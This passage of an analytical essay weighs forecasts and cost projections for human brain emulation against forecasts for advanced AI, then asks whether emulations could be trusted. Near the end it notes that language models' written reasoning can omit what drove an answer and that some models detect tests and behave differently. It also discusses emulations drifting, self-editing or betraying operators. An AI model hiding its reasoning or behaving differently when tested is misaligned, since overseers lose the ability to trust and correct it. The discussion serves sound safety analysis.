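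| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 50% by 2125 | behaviour indistinguishable from that of the brain copied |

Researchers at Fudan University met the loosest definition of a human emulation in 2024 by running a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons's definition requires much more, but it doesn't require copying a particular person, which he regards as a further and more speculative step. An emulation of a generic human wouldn't meet the definition in the neuroscientists' survey, so his date and the survey's are more than 75 years apart partly because they refer to different achievements.

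They also disagree about how difficult emulation is. The median neuroscientist gives a worm emulation even odds by 2045, at least a decade after Schons expects a fly or fish emulation. A worm is unusually hard to record, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

It is also unclear whether the emulations in these forecasts could learn. Schons lists the ability to change with experience among the requirements for any viable emulation. But Binder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, thinks the human model that Schons expects in the late 2040s would in effect be frozen, unable to learn from experience. If so, an emulation able to do a job would come later. None of these forecasts gives a separate date for a human emulation whose rules for changing with experience have been tested. One comes close by requiring an emulated human who is "functioning, lasting,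 sane", the standard Metaculus uses for a related question, which a frozen emulation would presumably fail.

Most of the dates this century also depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure. By Schons' figures, recording speeds rose about a thousandfold in 40 years, to roughly a million measurements a second, but a human brain would need 17 million times as many. Reaching that speed at the same pace would take almost another century. The alternative is to map one brain's structure and infer how its neurons behave from recordings of other members of the species. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that this could ever produce an emulation with the original's long-term memories, and the median answer was 40%. It rose to 62% if researchers could record the individual's own brain cells first. Forecasts that assume the inference works should therefore allow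 for a substantial chance that it doesn't.

### A projection from the cost of mapping

Sensitivity is easier to see in a simple projection. Suppose that mapping a mammal's brain costs $1,000 per neuron in 2026, about the figure Schons gives for proofreading alone. A human brain would then cost $86 trillion. If the cost falls by a factor f every decade, the wait until a map fits within a budget B is

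years = 10 × log(86 trillion / B) / log f

The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold in the nearly four decades between the first worm connectome and the recent zebrafish projects, or roughly 3.8-fold per decade. This is only a rough guide because the species have different neurons. The table also includes two faster rates. Its last column starts from $100 billion, Schons' estimate for a first human map at current prices once software does nearly all the proofreading.

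| Fall in cost per decade | $100 billion budget | $10 billion budget | $1 billion budget | $10 billion budget, proofreading already automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | 2077 | 2094 | 2111 | 2043 |
| 10-fold | 2055 | 2065 | 2075 | 2036 |
| 100-fold | 2041 | 2046 | 2051 | 2031 |

The projected date depends more on the starting cost and how fast costs fall than on the size of the budget. If costs fall tenfold each decade, spending ten times as much saves only ten years. In the middle row, assuming that automatic proofreading is nearly ready gives a date 29 years earlier than starting from what mapping costs now.

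Schons' late-2040s date requires either a roughly hundredfold fall in the cost per neuron each decade or automated proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, an even faster fall. Such a fall is possible, since proofreading made up nearly all of the cost and software may soon take it over, but it would be much faster than the historical rate.

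These dates are also only for when a map becomes affordable. Researchers would still have to carry out the scan and turn it into a working model, and the projection doesn't address whether anyone will know the update rules by then.

### Comparison with forecasts for advanced AI

Most forecasts for advanced AI are earlier than those for human emulation, and they have been getting earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect advanced AI by about 2030. Binder expects it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

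Expert surveys give later dates. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. According to the same review of forecasts, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The comparison also depends on definitions. The 2023 survey asked when machines would have taken over all human labour, and the median answer was 2116. Emulation looks about 70 years ahead if that date is compared with the one for Schons' generic brain, but about 90 years behind if the neuroscientists' date for a faithful copy is compared with the market estimates.

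A fairer method is to fix a date for advanced AI and ask how likely emulation is to exist by then. The table can give only ranges for the survey because participants named just three dates.

| Advanced AI arrives in | Chance emulation came first, from Sandberg's model | Chance from the neuroscientists' survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.4% | below 10% |
| 2053 | 25% | below 10% |
| 2064 | 50% | below 10% |
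| 2080 | 75% | between 10% and 50% |

The figures in Sandberg's column are somewhat too high because they leave out the futures in which emulation never arrives. Emulation has a serious chance of coming first only if advanced AI takes until at least the 2050s and Sandberg is closer to the truth than the neuroscientists. It could also come first if Schons' optimistic date holds and AI arrives around 2050, but the two would nearly tie, and the emulated human he predicts would be generic and possibly frozen. Otherwise, something would have to slow AI or speed up emulation, such as a decades-long pause on AI or emulation funding on the scale of today's AI industry.

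In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. This fits with Metaculus' date of 2073 for human brain emulation if most of the forecasters expect human-level AI within a decade or two.

The forecasts for AI and emulation aren't independent, though. If advanced AI arrives in 2035 and could help build an emulation within a few years, a human emulation might exist by 2040, long before most of the dates forecast here. Anyone who expects advanced AI in the 2030s but emulation in 2125 must think that AI would help very little, or that nobody would bother to build an emulation.

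### What AI can speed up before then

AI already speeds up tracing and proofreading, and AI methods also help fit models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer simulation software that supports automatic differentiation, in which a program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error. The program can then adjust thousands of parameters at once instead of trying combinations. McIntyre wants to extend this to the whole process, from scan to behaviour, so that the software could use errors in an emulated animal's behaviour to improve how it interprets the animal's brain scan.

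Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project. In Asimov Press, he points out that the project has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits how fast the work can go. Researchers also need expensive equipment, permission to use human brains, and years of practice with delicate methods.

As an invented example, suppose the remaining work would take 25 years: 15 for experiments, tissue preparation and building equipment, and ten for computer work such as tracing, programming and analysis. If AI did the computer work ten times faster, the project would take 16 years. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 15. To save more time, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, by designing better ones or replacing some with simulations. Today's AI can help a little with this. Binder's much shorter estimate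 of roughly a year assumes AI that can reduce the need for experiments extremely well.

### Results that would change the estimate by 2031

A complete mouse connectome would be informative mainly because its price would help estimate the cost of a human one. The US National Institutes of Health aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033, so a finished map by 2031 would be ahead of schedule. If a mouse map finished in 2031 cost $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron, a human map at the same rate would cost around $120 billion. If costs then fell tenfold per decade, the human map would reach $10 billion in about 2042 instead of 2065. If the mouse map cost $1 billion, the date would be about 2052.

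An emulated worm or fly that learns would be more informative about the science. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and check whether the emulation avoids the same smell while an emulation of an untrained fly doesn't. This would test whether the map had captured a particular animal's memory. They could then test the update rules by teaching both emulations something new and comparing them with living flies. A group that won a grant at the 2023 workshop proposed something similar, starting with the simplest set of neurons in which it could verify a memory.

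The median neuroscientist gives a worm emulation only a 10% chance by 2035, so success by 2031 would be surprising. If the 80-year gap between worm and human emulation stayed the same, the estimated date for a human emulation would move from 2125 to 2111. But such early success would suggest that emulation in general is easier than neuroscientists think, so the gap should shrink too.

The most relevant result for human emulation may come from zebrafish. Once researchers have mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of the same larva, they can withhold some neurons' recordings and try to predict them from structure and molecules. If this works well, even in fish that nobody recorded, the main assumption behind emulating a human brain will look much safer. If it fails even with good data, cheaper scanning won't help much, and forecasts of human emulation this century will look too early.

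Schons' dates for emulating the mouse and human brains assume that the smaller fly and fish brains come first. If researchers have spent about $100 million on the fly and the fish by 2034 and still have no validated emulation of either, his dates for the mouse and the human should move back too.

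## Whether an emulated person could be trusted

Even if a human emulation arrives in time, people would have to trust it before giving it important research or power over others. The case for emulation as a safer route assumes that a copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. That assumption could be wrong if the copy is inaccurate, if an accurate copy changes in its unfamiliar circumstances, or if the original had unnoticed faults. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine, psychology and argument.

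### Errors in the copy

Binder worries most about the update rules. He thinks that if they were slightly wrong, an emulation would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original, much as someone might change after years of taking a drug. He also thinks wrong rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

His evidence is that small chemical changes noticeably affect people. Besides antidepressants, he cites sleep loss, which interferes with storing memories, and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), which make it harder to form new ones. The enzyme variant he mentions comes from the COMT gene and affects how the brain breaks down dopamine.

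The evidence about sedatives is strong, and doctors sometimes use them partly so that patients won't remember an unpleasant procedure. But benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, work within minutes by strengthening inhibitory signals between neurons, so they affect moment-to-moment signalling as well as learning. Their effects show that a small chemical error can alter a mind, but not that the update rules are especially fragile.

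The COMT example is much weaker. According to *Medical Marijuana and Treatment Personalization*, a 2025 review, one version of the enzyme is three to four times less active than the other. Yet *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* (2013) concludes that the variant has "little if any direct association with cognitive functioning". *Schoolchildren's autobiographical memory* (2021) describes a meta-analysis of brain scans in which people with the less active version used less of their prefrontal cortex during memory tasks, perhaps because they processed the information more efficiently. During emotional tasks, they used more of it. People whose scans differ may also behave the same way.

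This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a brain can tolerate a large error in one enzyme. But people born with a variant have had their whole lives to adapt to it, while an emulation would start with many errors at once. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect, and that small effects could interact strongly when combined.

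Binder contrasts the update rules with moment-to-moment signalling, which he considers robust because patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Many also remain recognisably themselves. But frontal lobe damage can make someone impulsive or indifferent to other people while leaving their speech and memory mostly intact. Patients also recover partly because the rest of the brain relearns what the missing part did, which requires working update rules. An injury usually leaves much of the brain healthy, whereas a wrong rule would affect every synapse that follows it.

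Commercial or military pressure could make these problems worse. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warns that early emulations might resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" gradually altered to work better, and that anyone who waited for trustworthy ones could lose an enormous competitive advantage.

### Changed circumstances

An accurate copy would wake up without its old body, possibly with poor senses, and would know that its operators could pause or duplicate it. If it ran at five times human speed, a friend who took a day to answer a message would seem to take five days. It would find it easiest to socialize with other emulations, which at first might all be copies of itself.

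Evidence about isolated people is only a rough guide to how an emulated person would cope. Prisoners in solitary confinement often become anxious or depressed, but many had mental health problems already, and they have little to do and no choice about being there. Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica are a better comparison, because they volunteer, pass a selection process and have work to do. They often sleep badly and feel low, but most cope, although they know they will go home in the spring.

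Some AI safety writers suggest keeping emulations in a familiar, supportive virtual world with other people. That might work well for an emulation whose job is to think about ethics. It would be harder to arrange for one that negotiates with governments or guards a data centre, since it would have to deal with people who want to manipulate it.

Power is probably a bigger concern than loneliness. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that very few autocrats in history have served their citizens well, though he admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. Careful selection of volunteers would largely solve the problem if ruthless people are more likely to seize power, but it would help much less if power itself corrupts people. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because countries almost never give absolute power to someone chosen for kindness.

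*Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes a related worry that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power. Parents are a counterexample, since most treat their babies well despite having almost complete power over them, but evolution gave parents strong feelings towards their own children, and an emulation wouldn't necessarily feel anything similar towards eight billion strangers. The page also quotes the view that a human is "safe" only in the sense of having passed tests in a very narrow range of situations. An emulation with thousands of copies of itself would be far outside that range.

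An emulation might also be able to edit its own mind. It could start with something harmless, like reducing its need for sleep, and then remove the anxiety or guilt that distracted it from work. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once someone starts editing them. This danger is easier to control than the effects of power, because operators could keep the emulation from accessing its own files. But the plan to turn an emulation into a superintelligence with human values depends on such edits.

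### Faults that a perfect copy would keep

TsviBT describes a successful emulation as in a sense "aligned or mostly-aligned", despite the risk from its power and its disconnection from humanity. Dearnaley thinks this kind of claim confuses having human desires, as Stalin did, with caring about other people's. In Dearnaley's view, emulations wouldn't be aligned with humanity or with each other, because people aren't.

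Dearnaley counts an agent as aligned only if it has no self-interest at all and wants only what is best for the people it serves, a standard that even good parents don't meet. Nobody requires this of a surgeon or a judge. We trust them because they are reasonably decent and because other people can check their work and punish them if they misbehave. Dearnaley replies that these checks work only among people of roughly similar ability. He thinks that much cleverer emulations would need a legal system run by an aligned AI that was cleverer still, so uploading can't be the way to solve alignment because it would depend on having solved it already.

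If he is right, emulation should come second. But his argument is mostly about people who greatly enhance themselves. The first emulations would be about as clever as their originals and very expensive to run, so ordinary supervision might work reasonably well for a while.

Selecting whom to emulate could help too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, recommends screening the first people to be emulated for malevolent traits such as psychopathy and sadism. Its paper *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) explains that screening is difficult because people can lie on questionnaires and can charm or bribe the friends and colleagues who vouch for them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would probably train the software that interprets them on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those clever enough to avoid a diagnosis. *What is malevolence?*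 adds that people with such traits can also hold moral convictions, which makes the traits harder to recognise.

A simple calculation shows how much screening could achieve. Suppose 1% of volunteers are malevolent, and a test rejects 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. The share of malevolent people among those who pass is then

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11%

That is about one in 900, a big improvement. But if the chance of great power attracted malevolent people, so that they made up 10% of volunteers, 1.2% of those who passed would be malevolent, slightly worse than choosing an ordinary volunteer without a test. A mistake would also matter much more than in hiring an employee, because the project might copy the person thousands of times.

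### Tests of faithfulness

Linssen and Koene, who work with Carboncopies, propose giving the original and the emulation the same large set of tests. Some would compare brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others would be standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding. Testers could also ask about private memories and check professional skills. They aim for matching scores, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too.

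| Test | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original's recorded behaviour | lost memories, missing skills, a different temperament | motives that the original never had a reason to show |
| Response to a disturbance | a model that behaves normally only in calm conditions | faults that the disturbance doesn't affect |
| Long trial | slow changes in character | changes that come after the trial |

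Disturbing the brain and the emulation in the same way is a useful test because a wrong model can match ordinary behaviour by luck. Before the scan, doctors could give the volunteer a sedative, or stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. Testers could then simulate the same drug or pulse in the emulation. If it responded as the volunteer had, for example by becoming drowsy in the same way and making the same kinds of mistakes, they would have better evidence that it worked like the original. They could also run the emulation with smaller time steps or more precise numbers to check whether its behaviour depended on shortcuts in the software.

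Linssen and Koene consider even comprehensive tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They expect the experience of being uploaded to change people's personalities and goals, which would make it hard to tell a copying error from a normal reaction to an extraordinary event. They therefore suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload. Tests that early would catch missing memories and gross damage, but not the gradual drift that Binder worries about.

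### Why long-term character is hardest to check

Suppose each day of learning pushes one of the emulation's traits, such as patience, slightly away from where it would have gone in the original person. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total after n days is typically about √n times one day's error. If the update rule is wrong in a consistent direction, the total is n times one day's error.

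| Length of trial | Random errors | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.6 times one day's error | 7 times |
| 1,000 days | 32 times | 1,000 times |

Both errors might be too small to notice after a week, but after 1,000 days the consistent one could have produced a different person. Real brains have ways of keeping their activity within normal limits. These might slow the drift, but an emulation would have them only if modellers included them correctly.

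To recognise the drift, testers would need to know how the original would have changed over the same period. They could give the original and the emulation the same experiences and compare them, but destructive scanning makes this impossible because it kills the original. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to stay faithful to her goals, and its author suspects that even this would eventually fail. Records from before the scan would help, but if the volunteer was dying, the later ones might reflect the effects of illness and medication.

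Asking the emulation isn't a reliable alternative. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* argues that people approve of how their values have changed mainly because they judge the change by their new values.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If an emulation had a 1% chance of betraying its operators in each year of its own time, it would have about a 5% chance of going 300 years without a betrayal (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers would need roughly 300 emulated years without a betrayal to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. At five times human speed, 60 copies could complete this in a year, for about $21 billion by Binder's central estimate of running costs. But each copy would have lived for only five years, so the trial would provide little evidence of how it would behave in its tenth year. Copies of one person would also tend to make the same choices, so 60 of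 them wouldn't be 60 independent tests.

Researchers can test the method more easily than a particular person's copy. Carboncopies is building synthetic brains, computer models whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can try to reconstruct them from simulated scans. A synthetic original survives its scan, so they can run it alongside the copy and compare the two. This should expose many mistakes, but it can't reveal a biological mechanism that the designers left out of the synthetic brain.

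### Emulations and language models

Binder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI model. He argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models, and that by the time emulations exist, developers will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI. Defenders of emulation answer that human motives are at least familiar.

As of 2026, researchers can't reliably determine a language model's motives by looking inside it. They can find patterns in its internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. But they can't reliably tell from this how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tested. The model's written reasoning can leave out what produced an answer, and some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

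An emulation would also be software, so it would be equally open to inspection. Linssen and Koene expect that outsiders could read its memories and mental states comparatively easily, though they say nobody can yet decode spikes in general. One commenter on *3. Uploading* expects that researchers could use existing knowledge of the brain and complete access to an emulation to make it far more aligned than an unfamiliar neural network, but admits that experimenting on a human mind this way would be dystopian. Bradley and Saad think that aligning future language models could involve similar wrongs if those models matter morally.

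Language models currently have an advantage over emulations because people have practical experience with them. Researchers have spent years developing tools for them, and huge numbers of people use them, so many of their ordinary faults are found quickly. The first emulation would have no such record. It would also need over a thousand times as many chips as a leading AI model, which would make its activity much harder to search through.

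Familiarity is still an advantage for an accurate emulation. When a person expresses remorse, we know from experience what that usually means, while a language model can produce the same words for reasons unrelated to remorse. For a decision that nobody could check afterwards, a faithful copy of a well-chosen person would probably be safer than today's AI. But the first human emulations may well be composites of many people, adjusted until they work. These composites would sound just as human as a faithful copy, so people could easily trust them more than they should.
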